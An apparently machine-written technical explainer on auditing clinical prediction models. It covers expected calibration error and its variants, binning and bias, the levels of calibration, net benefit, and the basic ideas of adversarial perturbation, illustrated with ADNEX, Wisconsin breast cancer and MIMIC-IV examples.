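# Evaluating the calibration and adversarial robustness of clinical prediction models

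## Clinical prediction models and what an audit of them tests

A clinical prediction model uses data about a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as having a disease, relapsing or dying. Statisticians call this outcome the event. Hospitals use the probability to help decide whom to treat, test or refer, and an audit tests how far they can rely on it. An auditor can measure properties such as calibration (whether the predicted probabilities match how often the event occurs) and adversarial robustness (whether the predictions stay about the same when someone makes small changes to the input that are designed to alter them).

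Clinical prediction models vary a good deal in their inputs and complexity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model that predicts whether a patient having surgery for an obstructive colon cancer will need a permanent stoma, and another that checks electrocardiograms recorded during a normal heart rhythm for signs of atrial fibrillation. The stoma model uses a short row of demographic, clinical and laboratory values, while the electrocardiogram model uses a waveform and needs a deep neural network to process it. Models that use a row of values are easier to follow, and logistic regression is the simplest of them.

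### From measurements to a decision

A logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results into a single score z, and converts the score to a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Large negative scores give risks near 0 and large positive scores give risks near 1. Researchers find the weights by fitting the model to training data, which are records of past patients with known outcomes. A random forest runs the patient's data through many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and averages the trees' predictions. XGBoost also uses decision trees, but builds them one after another so that each corrects some of the error the earlier ones left. All of these methods give the doctor a probability between 0 and 100%.

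Before a doctor can use that number to decide what to do, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which a patient gets the treatment, test or referral. Suppose a model predicts a 12% risk of malignancy for a woman with an ovarian tumour. She has the advanced operation for cancer if her hospital uses a threshold of 10%, but a more conservative operation if it uses 15%.

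The choice of threshold is a judgement about harms, as Van Calster and colleagues explain. At a threshold of 10%, a hospital accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour, which means it values operating on a cancer at nine times the harm of a needless operation. At 5% it accepts up to nineteen needless operations per cancer, and at 40% only three for every two cancers. When the researchers discussed this decision with clinicians from different countries, the acceptable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, so two sensible surgeons could choose different operations for the same 12% risk. The invented patient is also close enough to the 10% threshold that a modest error in the probability would change her treatment.

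### Ranking patients and sizing their risks

A model can rank patients by risk well and still estimate their actual risks poorly. The ability to rank is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

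Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, as a case study. Their data cover 894 women, 434 with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one. Of the 199,640 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, ADNEX gave the malignant tumour the higher risk in about 91%, for an AUROC of 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones.

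If every one of the model's predicted risks were divided by 100, a woman at 60% would drop to 0.6% and a woman at 12% would drop to 0.12%. The women would still be ranked in the same order, so the AUROC would stay at exactly 0.91. But no predicted risk could be above 1%, so nobody would reach the threshold, and all 414 of the cancers that the model had caught would go unflagged. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would see no difference between the two versions.

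They differ in calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 12 in every 100 patients given a 12% risk turn out to have the event. ADNEX, with its risks unaltered, underestimated risk considerably across nearly the whole range. Its predictions for the 894 women add up to roughly 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, 23% more than predicted. This matters most just under the 10% threshold, where a woman with a predicted risk of 9% may well have belonged above it.

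Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. A model that gave all 894 women the same risk of 49%, the share with cancer, would be right on average but could not distinguish women with cancer from those without, so its AUROC would be 0.5. An auditor therefore needs to measure calibration separately, usually with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups patients by predicted risk and averages the gap between predicted risk and observed outcomes across the groups.

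### Testing a model on patients it has not seen

A model nearly always performs better on the patients it was trained on than on others, so researchers test it on patients who weren't in the training data. In internal validation, these patients come from the same population as the training data. For instance, researchers may set aside a fifth of the records before fitting the model, then test it on those records. In external validation, the patients come from another place, period or setting in which a hospital might want to use the model.

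The ADNEX figures above come from an external validation. The model's developers fitted it to 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, while the 894 women joined a later study between 2015 and 2019. ADNEX ranked the newer patients well but underestimated their risks. A held-out share of the original patients would have included none of these women, so testing on it could not have shown how the model would perform on them.

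External validation is more demanding than internal validation, but even a good one leaves questions open. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends checks for a development team to make before clinical evaluation starts, including calibration and robustness. It defines robustness as steady performance when data are missing, across subgroups of patients, and when the model is used in a later period or at another hospital. These conditions arise unintentionally in ordinary care, whereas an adversarial test concerns changes that someone chooses.

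### Inputs changed to mislead a model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the output wrong. The idea became famous through images, where noise too faint for a viewer to notice can make a neural network misread a picture. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that linear models are vulnerable as well, and the invented patient shows why. Suppose her 12% risk comes from a logistic regression. Her score z is then −1.99, and a risk of 10% corresponds to a score of −2.20, so lowering her score by a little over 0.2 moves her below the threshold. Small changes to eight measurements are enough if each lowers the score by 0.026. Her tumour is unchanged, and no single value need look odd.

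The effect of the changes depends mostly on their direction. Ordinary measurement errors push the score both up and down and partly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses every change to push the score the same way. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that auditors most often start with, does this in one step by moving every input a small, fixed amount in whichever direction increases the model's error.

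An attacker needs some knowledge of the model to find those directions, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by how much the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate how each input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be probabilities or only yes-or-no answers. Black-box attacks are slower, though NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some attackers have partial knowledge. For instance, they may know which features the model uses and have similar patient data, but lack the model itself.

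An attacker without access to the model's internals can also build a surrogate, a model trained to do the same job. The attacker finds harmful changes using the surrogate and then tries them on the real target. They often work there too, because different models tend to learn overlapping boundaries between the classes. Auditors use surrogates because some models, such as random forests, don't have the gradient (slope) that FGSM needs. A random forest's output stays flat until a measurement crosses one of the trees' cut-off points, and then it jumps. The auditor therefore computes the gradient on a surrogate that has one. If the attack fails, the target may be robust, or the surrogate may be too unlike it.

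A fraudulent biller has the plainest motive for altering a patient's data to change a model's output. *Rebirth of Distributed AI*, a review of research on digital health, observes that if insurers let models rule on reimbursement, many people will want to influence the outputs for their own benefit. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical ophthalmology case from Finlayson and colleagues, in which official guidelines require coverage of a procedure once a patient meets set criteria. A clinic that wants the fee then gains by altering the input until the patient appears to meet them. Such a biller controls the data but perhaps sees only the model's approvals and refusals, so the attack would be black-box or would go through a surrogate. An intruder in the hospital's computer systems might reach any patient's record, and possibly the model file as well. Both attackers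 must be able to alter an input, however much they know about the model.

Auditors often perturb the data with no actual attacker in mind, to find out how badly the model can fail under the worst small change. NIST gives such worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, whose assumptions it considers very strong, and adds that researchers have shown many attacks only in research settings. A poor result shows that a damaging change exists, but not how likely anyone is to make it.

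### What an audit adds, and the data behind one

Internal and external validation usually measure how well a model performs on patients' values as the hospital recorded them. An adversarial audit changes those values and measures performance again. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) describes such an audit of six models, three that predict whether a breast mass is malignant and three that predict death in hospital. The audit measures the drop in AUROC under FGSM and the ECE on the unaltered test records. A privacy test tries to infer from a model's outputs whether a given patient was in its training data. The last test moves a patient's values step by step towards those of a patient with the opposite outcome and counts the steps until the prediction flips. A weighted sum of the four results gives a Security Posture Score out of 100. The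 preprint mainly tests whether AI agents can carry out the audit unaided, but it also publishes reference results for the six models.

The breast models use the Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer dataset, which is freely available from the UCI Machine Learning Repository (*Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)*, 1995). It has 569 samples and 30 features. Each sample comes from a fine-needle aspirate, a few cells drawn out of a breast mass through a thin needle, and the features describe the cell nuclei in a digitized image. The features are the mean, the standard error, and the average of the three largest values for each of ten properties, such as radius, area and smoothness. Eniolade trained on 455 samples and held out 114 for testing.

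This dataset is clean but small. scikit-learn's *Toy datasets*, which documents the Python library's copy, lists 212 malignant and 357 benign samples and includes a warning that such datasets are often too small to represent real tasks. If the 114 test samples have the same mix as the full dataset, only about 42 of them are malignant. The features also have very different scales. Mean area ranges from 143.5 to 2,501 and mean smoothness from 0.053 to 0.163, so a numerical change that is negligible for mean area can be very large for mean smoothness.

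The mortality models use records from *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), a database of patients at a single Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Its current version covers patients admitted between 2008 and 2022 and includes 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people. The compilers removed identifying details but deliberately did not clean the data, and they caution that implausible values may remain. Researchers must obtain credentials to use it. Eniolade took 57,839 training records and 12,395 test records from the database, with eight features: heart rate, respiratory rate, blood oxygen saturation, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, temperature, age and sex. All eight were already on a standardized scale, so the mismatch between area and smoothness does not affect them.

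For both datasets, the test records come from the same source as the training records, so the audit's results count as internal validation and cannot show how the models would perform at a second hospital. The intensive-care split contains 70,234 records, but only 65,366 people in the database had intensive-care stays, so some patients must appear more than once. Eniolade does not report whether the split kept each patient's records together. If some patients had stays in both the training and test sets, the test was somewhat easier than one using only new patients.

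## How expected calibration error is computed

A single outcome cannot confirm or refute a predicted risk. If a woman's predicted risk of a malignant tumour is 12%, the prediction is compatible with her having one or not. Expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore computed from bins, which are groups of patients with similar predicted risks.

### The calculation by hand

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 100 patients and sorts their predicted risks into five bins, each 20 percentage points wide. For each bin, the auditor calculates the absolute difference between the mean predicted risk and the observed frequency of the event, then multiplies it by the bin's share of the patients so that larger bins count for more. The ECE is the sum of these weighted differences.

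| Predicted risk | Patients | Mean prediction | Events | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 40 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 20–40% | 25 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 40–60% | 15 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 60–80% | 10 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 80–100% | 10 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.058. As a formula,

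ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

where n is the number of patients, nₖ the number in bin k, ȳₖ the observed frequency in that bin and p̄ₖ its mean prediction.

Across all five bins, the predicted and observed event counts differ by a total of 5.8 per 100 patients. In the lowest bin, for example, the model predicted 3.2 events and 4 happened, and in the next it predicted 7.5 and 10 happened. Ignoring the sign of each difference matters here because the model overestimated risk in the top bin and underestimated it in three others. If the signs were kept, the top bin would offset part of the other errors and the total would drop to 3.8 per 100.

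Some researchers square the gaps, average them, and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. This gives an ECE of 0.072 for the same table, so two ECEs are comparable only if they use the same version of the formula.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 2020) credit the name "expected calibration error" (ECE) to Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, 2015), whose paper is about correcting the probabilities of models with two possible outcomes. Roelofs and colleagues also point out that the name is slightly wrong because ECE is calculated from a sample, and they prefer to read the E as "estimated".

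*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which later papers often cite, found that the neural networks of the time were becoming worse calibrated even as they made fewer classification errors. That trend did not hold for every later design. Eniolade cites a 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues in which vision transformers, a newer type of image model, were better calibrated without any correction than the older convolutional networks.

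### Event ECE and top-label ECE

The calculation above gives event ECE, which uses the predicted risk of the event. Many machine-learning papers calculate top-label ECE instead. A model that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has no single event to predict, so researchers compare its confidence in the category it picks with how often that pick is right. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe this version in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. They group the data into bins by the probability of the predicted class, then compare each bin's mean probability (the confidence) with its share of correct predictions (the accuracy).

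For a model with two outcomes, the versions of ECE can give completely different results. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a risk of 20%, and 30% of them have the event. It gives another 500 a risk of 80%, and 90% of them have the event. Each group has a gap of 0.10 between predicted and observed risk and contains half the patients, so the event ECE is 0.10. The model predicted 500 events, and 600 occurred.

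Top-label ECE counts the first group as 500 predictions of "no event" with a confidence of 0.8, of which 70% are correct, and the second group as 500 predictions of "event" with the same confidence, of which 90% are correct. All 1,000 patients therefore fall into one bin, with an average accuracy of 0.8. The top-label ECE is 0, even though every predicted risk is ten percentage points too low. A hospital that treats patients with a predicted risk above 25% would leave the whole first group untreated, although it should have treated them based on their observed risk of 30%.

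The errors cancel because top-label ECE groups predictions by confidence in the more likely outcome, so risks of 10% and 90% both count as 90% confidence. Underestimating a low risk makes a model overconfident and underestimating a high risk makes it underconfident, so the two errors offset each other when they fall in the same bin. If the bins are symmetric around 50%, as ten equal-width bins are, a two-outcome model's top-label ECE is equal to or lower than its event ECE.

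Top-label ECE detects a model whose risks are too extreme at both ends, since that model is overconfident both above and below a risk of 0.5. It can miss a model whose risks are too high throughout or too low throughout. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model from the previous section, was close to this case because its risks were too low across nearly the whole range. Event ECE is the relevant version for a hospital that acts on the predicted risk of an event.

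Clinical papers do not always make clear which version of ECE they used. *MedML*, on predicting hospitalization and severity in children with COVID-19, clearly defines event ECE. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability* uses the top-label formula, which suits its task of assigning codes to clinical documents.

*Multimodal deep learning for COVID-19 prognosis prediction in the emergency department* (Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues, 2023) does not make clear which version of ECE was calculated. Its models predict death within 30 days and admission to intensive care, and it defines ECE as the difference between the fraction of correct predictions in a bin and the mean of the probabilities in it. If those are probabilities of death, this definition gives large errors for well-calibrated predictions. Among patients with a well-calibrated 5% risk,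 a prediction of survival is correct 95% of the time, so the gap would be 0.90. The reported mean ECEs range from 0.04 to 0.12 in a group where 20% died, which is too low for that reading, so Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues presumably calculated one of the two standard versions.

Eniolade's audit has the same ambiguity. It compares "bin accuracy and bin confidence" in ten bins of predicted probability. This wording fits top-label ECE, but other authors also use it for event ECE.

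### Where the bins go

The bins in the worked table have equal width, the usual choice. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 equal-width bins as the most popular setting in machine learning, while several of the clinical papers here use ten. Equal widths work poorly when predictions bunch together. If a model predicts a rare event, most patients fall in the lowest bin and the other bins hold only a few, so one or two outcomes determine the observed frequency in those bins.

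Equal-count bins avoid this by placing the same number of patients in each. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses 15 of them because equal-width bins can leave the high-confidence end empty when one class is much rarer. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two schemes on simulated data modelled on ten image classifiers. They had set the true calibration error themselves, so they could measure how far off each estimate was on average. Equal-count bins came closer in every comparison.

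Any bin can hide opposing errors, but wide bins hide more. Equal-count bins are wide where patients are sparse. If a model gives nine-tenths of its patients a risk below 10%, the last of ten bins runs from 10% to the highest prediction, perhaps 90%. If the model underestimates risk at the lower end of that bin and overestimates it at the upper end, the two errors offset each other in the bin's averages, and neither shows up in the ECE.

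Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer patients in each bin, which makes the estimate noisier. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the error for both schemes and the number of bins that minimizes it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a variant that addresses the cancellation by dividing each of 15 confidence bins into ten according to how close a case lies to others in the data. This leaves even fewer patients in each bin, so the variant needs a large test set.

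### How much ECE chance produces

Even a perfectly calibrated model will get a positive ECE on nearly any finite test set. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so chance differences between predicted and observed frequencies add up instead of cancelling out. An ECE above zero therefore does not show that a model is miscalibrated. The ECE expected from chance alone is easy to estimate.

Take a bin of nₖ patients who all have a true risk p, and suppose the model predicts exactly p. The observed frequency still varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/nₖ). It roughly follows a normal distribution centred on p, and a normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its centre. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

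√(2/π) · √(p(1−p)/nₖ).

If the 114 patients in the breast cancer test set from Eniolade's audit were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would have about 11.4 patients. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected gap would then be about 0.05 in the bins centred on 5% and 95%, and about 0.12 in those centred on 45% and 55%. The expected ECE, which is the average over all ten bins, would be 0.094.

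The floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. With the same even spread over ten bins, the floor is about 0.045 for 500 patients, 0.032 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. Using more bins raises it, and with 15 bins it would be about 0.11 for the 114 patients.

The floor also depends on where the predictions lie. If half of the 114 patients had a predicted risk of 2% and the other half 98%, the floor would be only about 0.015, because outcomes vary less when risks are close to 0 or 1 and the patients fill two bins instead of ten. A model that separates benign from malignant masses almost perfectly tends to make predictions like these, so 0.09 is too high a floor for it. An auditor can find the right floor by simulating an outcome for every patient, using the predicted risk as the true probability, then calculating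 the ECE and repeating this many times.

The raw ECE of 0.058 in the worked table can be misleading, because a perfectly calibrated model with the same predictions would average about 0.067 by the same formula. It is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, even though three of the five bins have gaps of ten points.

Roelofs and colleagues also estimated how many cases a test set needs to detect miscalibration. They simulated models with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1 and known amounts of miscalibration, and accepted a 5% false alarm rate for perfectly calibrated models. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, a test could reliably detect only errors above 10%. These figures are rough guides, because they use the squared form of the error and would differ for a model with clustered predictions. The results still suggest that 114 patients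 are enough to expose a badly calibrated model but not to show that a model is well calibrated.

### Intervals and corrected estimates

Auditors often report a bootstrap interval to show how uncertain an estimate is. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original patients, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the measure on the new set, repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

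This range can mislead for ECE. Roelofs and colleagues note that resampling can estimate an estimator's variance but not its bias, the systematic error that the chance floor causes. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, so the resampled ECEs for the worked table would average about 0.09, well above the 0.058 that the interval is meant to describe. Since an ECE is never negative, the interval will almost never reach zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) develops an interval for the squared form of ECE.

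Debiased estimators correct for the upward bias that chance variation causes in the ECE. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) draw new frequencies for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the observed frequency ȳₖ, with variance ȳₖ(1−ȳₖ)/nₖ. They use the average rise in ECE as an estimate of the bias and subtract it from the original ECE. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with a direct calculation, which is faster.

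In the worked table, the rise is about 0.032, and subtracting it lowers the ECE from 0.058 to 0.026. The correction is incomplete because the observed frequencies it starts from already contain noise, and Kumar and colleagues call the method a heuristic. It can also overshoot and give a slightly negative ECE. Even so, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* recommends debiased estimates for formal tests of calibration, because tests based on the ordinary ECE reject well-calibrated models too often.

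Roelofs and colleagues propose a different correction, which adjusts the number of bins. Their sweep estimator starts with a few equal-count bins and adds one at a time as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. A dip suggests that the bins have become so small that noise dominates the observed frequencies. In their simulations, the sweep estimator did best on models with realistic miscalibration, but a debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated ones.

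When they used ECE to pick the best of three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers, the standard version agreed with their best estimate of the truth in three cases and the sweep version in seven.

Smooth estimators do not use bins. Equal-width bins can separate patients with predicted risks of 19.9% and 20.1% while grouping those at 20.1% and 39.9% together. A kernel estimator compares each prediction with a weighted average of outcomes among patients with similar predictions, giving the closest predictions the most weight. This removes the arbitrary bin edges, but the analyst still has to choose how far apart "similar" predictions can be. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the kernel estimator had the smallest bias of all the estimators for perfectly calibrated models and by far the largest for realistic ones. They blame the large bias on its rule for setting that distance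 and the shape of its weights.

### A 2026 evaluation of breast cancer models

*Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer detection* (Nayak and Panicker, 2026) is a recent clinical example of these choices. Nayak and Panicker tested five types of model on each of six public datasets. Three datasets are tabular: the Wisconsin samples that Eniolade also used, features extracted from mammograms (CSAW-CC), and US cancer registry records in which the event is death (SEER). The other three contain microscope or ultrasound images.

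They calculated event ECE with ten equal-width bins. In their formula, "accuracy" means the share of patients in a bin who truly belong to the positive class. For each dataset, they trained on 70% of the records and measured ECE on the remaining 30%, which is 171 samples for Wisconsin. The values for the three datasets without images were as follows.

| Model | Wisconsin | CSAW-CC | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
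| Logistic regression | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.047 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Random forest | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.062 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Decision tree | 0.082 | 0.115 | 0.080 |

Logistic regression did best on all three, which Nayak and Panicker attribute to its training, which optimizes the probabilities directly. Naive Bayes and the single decision tree did worst. Naive Bayes treats the features as unrelated within each class, so it counts related features as separate pieces of evidence and predicts risks that are too extreme.

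The decision tree's ECE values are probably just its error rates. A tree that keeps splitting until every group of training patients has the same outcome predicts only 0 or 1, so its ECE equals its share of wrong predictions. The three values exactly match 14 errors in 171 patients, 67 in 584 and 97 in 1,208. If this explanation is correct, the tree was right for about 92% of the registry patients, whereas Nayak and Panicker report 98.5% accuracy for it on a different split of the same data.

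They give 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and AUROC but none for ECE, so it is hard to tell which differences in ECE are real. With 171 patients and evenly spread predictions, the chance floor would be about 0.077, higher than every Wisconsin ECE except the decision tree's. The true floor must be lower, because models this accurate make mostly extreme predictions, but the 0.015 gap between logistic regression and gradient boosting could easily be noise. On the registry data, the top three models are within 0.0014 of one another, too close to rank.

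On the image datasets, ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.063 for the two sets of microscope images and from 0.053 to 0.082 for the ultrasound images. Nayak and Panicker acknowledge that the ultrasound estimates are noisy because the dataset is small. With a test set of 234 images, 30% of the total, ECE has a floor of about 0.065 if the predictions are evenly spread. To save time, Nayak and Panicker also trained separate models on a shorter schedule for the calibration tests, so these ECEs don't describe the models in the paper's accuracy results. They caution that the calibration results show only how the designs compare.

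The paper has "independent" in its title but includes no external validation, a gap listed in its limitations section. Its accuracy results also need checking because, for logistic regression, gradient boosting and the decision tree, all five performance measures on the Wisconsin data are within 0.01 percentage points of those on the mammography data. Two unrelated datasets, with 114 and 389 test cases, are unlikely to produce such a match by chance. The ECE values do differ between the datasets, but until someone explains the match, the paper is more useful for learning how researchers calculate ECE than for judging which breast cancer model is well calibrated.

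## What expected calibration error leaves out

Even when measured precisely, ECE gives only the average size of a model's calibration errors. It does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, how close the errors are to the decision threshold, or which patients they affect. Two models with the same ECE can therefore lead a hospital to treat very different groups of patients.

### Two models with the same ECE

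Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, and tests two models on the same 1,000 patients. The patients fall into three groups.

| Patients | Events | Observed frequency | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 250 | 35 | 14% | 6% | 14% |
| 250 | 150 | 60% | 60% | 52% |

Each model's predicted risk is off by eight percentage points for a quarter of the patients and correct for the rest, so each has an ECE of 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. Both rank the groups in the same order, which gives them the same AUROC, and both predict 175 events when 195 happen.

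Model A predicts a 6% risk for the middle group, whose actual risk is 14%. This error moves the group below the treatment threshold, so the hospital leaves these 250 patients untreated, and 35 of them have the event. Model B predicts a 52% risk for the high-risk group, whose actual risk is 60%. The hospital treats those patients either way, so Model B's error changes no treatment decisions.

The result depends on the treatment threshold. If the hospital treated patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more, Model A's error would change no treatment decisions either. If the threshold were 55%, Model A's error would be harmless, but Model B's would leave 250 patients untreated, 150 of whom have the event.

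ECE also ignores the direction of an error. Suppose a model predicted a 14% risk for 250 patients, of whom 6% had the outcome. This error would add the same 0.02 to the ECE as Model A's, but at a threshold of 10% the hospital would now treat 250 patients it should have left untreated.

### Four levels of calibration

Clinical statisticians use more detailed descriptions of calibration than a single average. Van Calster and colleagues define four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before, and measure most of them for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, using data from the 894 women in its external validation.

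**Mean calibration** requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall frequency of the event. The usual measure is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means the predicted risks are too low on average. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29).

The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error in log-odds. The log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the score z of a logistic regression. The analyst fits

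log-odds of the event = α + L

where L is the log-odds of the model's prediction and α is the intercept. A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0, and a positive intercept means that the risks are too low. For ADNEX it was 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01). Adding 0.81 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so a predicted risk of 9% becomes 18% and a predicted risk of 5% becomes nearly 11%.

**Weak calibration** also requires the predictions to have the right spread. The analyst now fits

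log-odds of the event = α + βL

where β is the calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which is a common sign of overfitting. With a slope of 0.5 and an α of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% really have a risk of 75%, and those at 10% have a risk of 25%. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the average. One supplementary table in the preprint states this rule backwards, but its simulations confirm the version here: doubling all the log-odds of a correct model produced a slope of 0.50.

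ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predicted risks was about right. The slope and intercept together show that the model's main fault was underestimating risk fairly uniformly. Its ECE of 0.091 (0.072 to 0.117) gives the size of this error, but not its direction or how uniform it was.

A model has **moderate calibration**, which is calibration in the usual sense, if the observed frequency matches the prediction at every predicted risk. Analysts check this with a calibration plot, which has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The plot can show one point for each of five or ten groups of patients, or a smooth curve fitted to individual patients. ADNEX's curve was above the diagonal almost everywhere.

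ECE belongs to this level because it is the average vertical distance between the grouped points and the diagonal. The integrated calibration index, which was 0.094 for ADNEX, is the same average computed from the smooth curve. The plot shows where the curve leaves the diagonal and on which side, but both averages discard this information.

**Strong calibration** requires the predictions to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a risk of 12%, and the event occurs in 4 of the 100 young patients and 20 of the 100 old ones. The overall frequency is 24 in 200, or 12%, so the group adds nothing to the ECE. But if the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it treats 100 young patients whose risk is only 4%.

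In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, ECE barely detected this kind of error. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients with known risks, then moved nearly every risk up or down by four percentage points at random. The average ECE rose only from 0.033 to 0.036, and the 0.033 for the correct risks was mostly due to chance.

Some researchers consider strong calibration unachievable in practice. An analyst can still check it partially by drawing separate calibration plots for important subgroups, as they did for ADNEX in women before and after menopause.

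### What miscalibration costs in decisions

A calibration plot shows where the errors are, but someone still has to work out whether they matter for treatment. Net benefit does this for a chosen threshold. It counts the patients treated correctly and subtracts the patients treated needlessly, with a weight that reflects how much harm the needless treatment does:

Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

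Here N is the number of patients, TP the number treated who have the event, FP the number treated who do not, and t the decision threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the weight on false positives is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, which matches the nine-to-one trade-off implied by that threshold.

ADNEX's 414 correct and 164 needless flags at this threshold, among 894 women, give a net benefit of

414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443.

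This number means little until it is compared with the net benefit of treating everyone or no one. Giving all 894 women the advanced operation has a net benefit of 0.428, and giving it to none has a net benefit of 0. ADNEX's net benefit is 0.014 higher than that of treating everyone, which is equivalent to avoiding about 13 needless advanced operations per 100 women without missing any more cancers. Van Calster and colleagues repeated the comparison across a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis, and found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

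In the invented example, Model B leads the hospital to treat 185 patients with the event and 315 without it. Its net benefit is 0.150, the same as if its predictions were perfectly calibrated. Model A leads the hospital to treat 150 patients with the event and 100 without it, for a net benefit of 0.139. With Model A instead of Model B, the hospital misses 35 more patients who needed treatment and spares 215 who did not. Because one missed patient counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments, sparing the 215 offsets only about 24 of the 35 misses.

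Miscalibration can also make a model worse than having no model. In the same set of simulations, one distorted model raised every patient's log-odds by 0.75 and another lowered them by 1. Their ECEs were almost equal, at 0.145 and 0.148, and both had an AUROC of 0.746. But the first overestimated risk, with an O:E ratio of 0.68, and the second underestimated it, with a ratio of 1.94. At a threshold of 10%, the overestimating model had a net benefit of 0.229 and the underestimating model 0.210. About 30% of the simulated patients had the event, so treating everyone would give 0.227. A hospital would therefore do better to treat everyone than to use the underestimating model, while the overestimating model would still be slightly useful.

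ECE can fall sharply while decisions barely improve. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX by refitting its intercept and slope, its ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017, but its net benefit at a 10% threshold rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that recalibration moved 118 more women above the threshold, of whom 13 (11%) had a malignant tumour. At that threshold, operating on a group with an 11% risk is barely better than not operating. The change was important for the 13 women with cancer, but it also led to 105 needless operations.

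The ECE of 0.017 is also optimistic, because the researchers measured it on the same women they used to fit the correction. Its bootstrap interval, 0.019 to 0.050, excludes the estimate because resampling biases ECE upward.

### The STRATOS assessment of 32 measures

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their guidance for STRATOS, an international initiative that advises researchers on statistical methods for observational studies. They assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no incorrect model can be expected to score better than the correct probabilities. It should also have a clear focus, which means it should either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the harms of wrong decisions.

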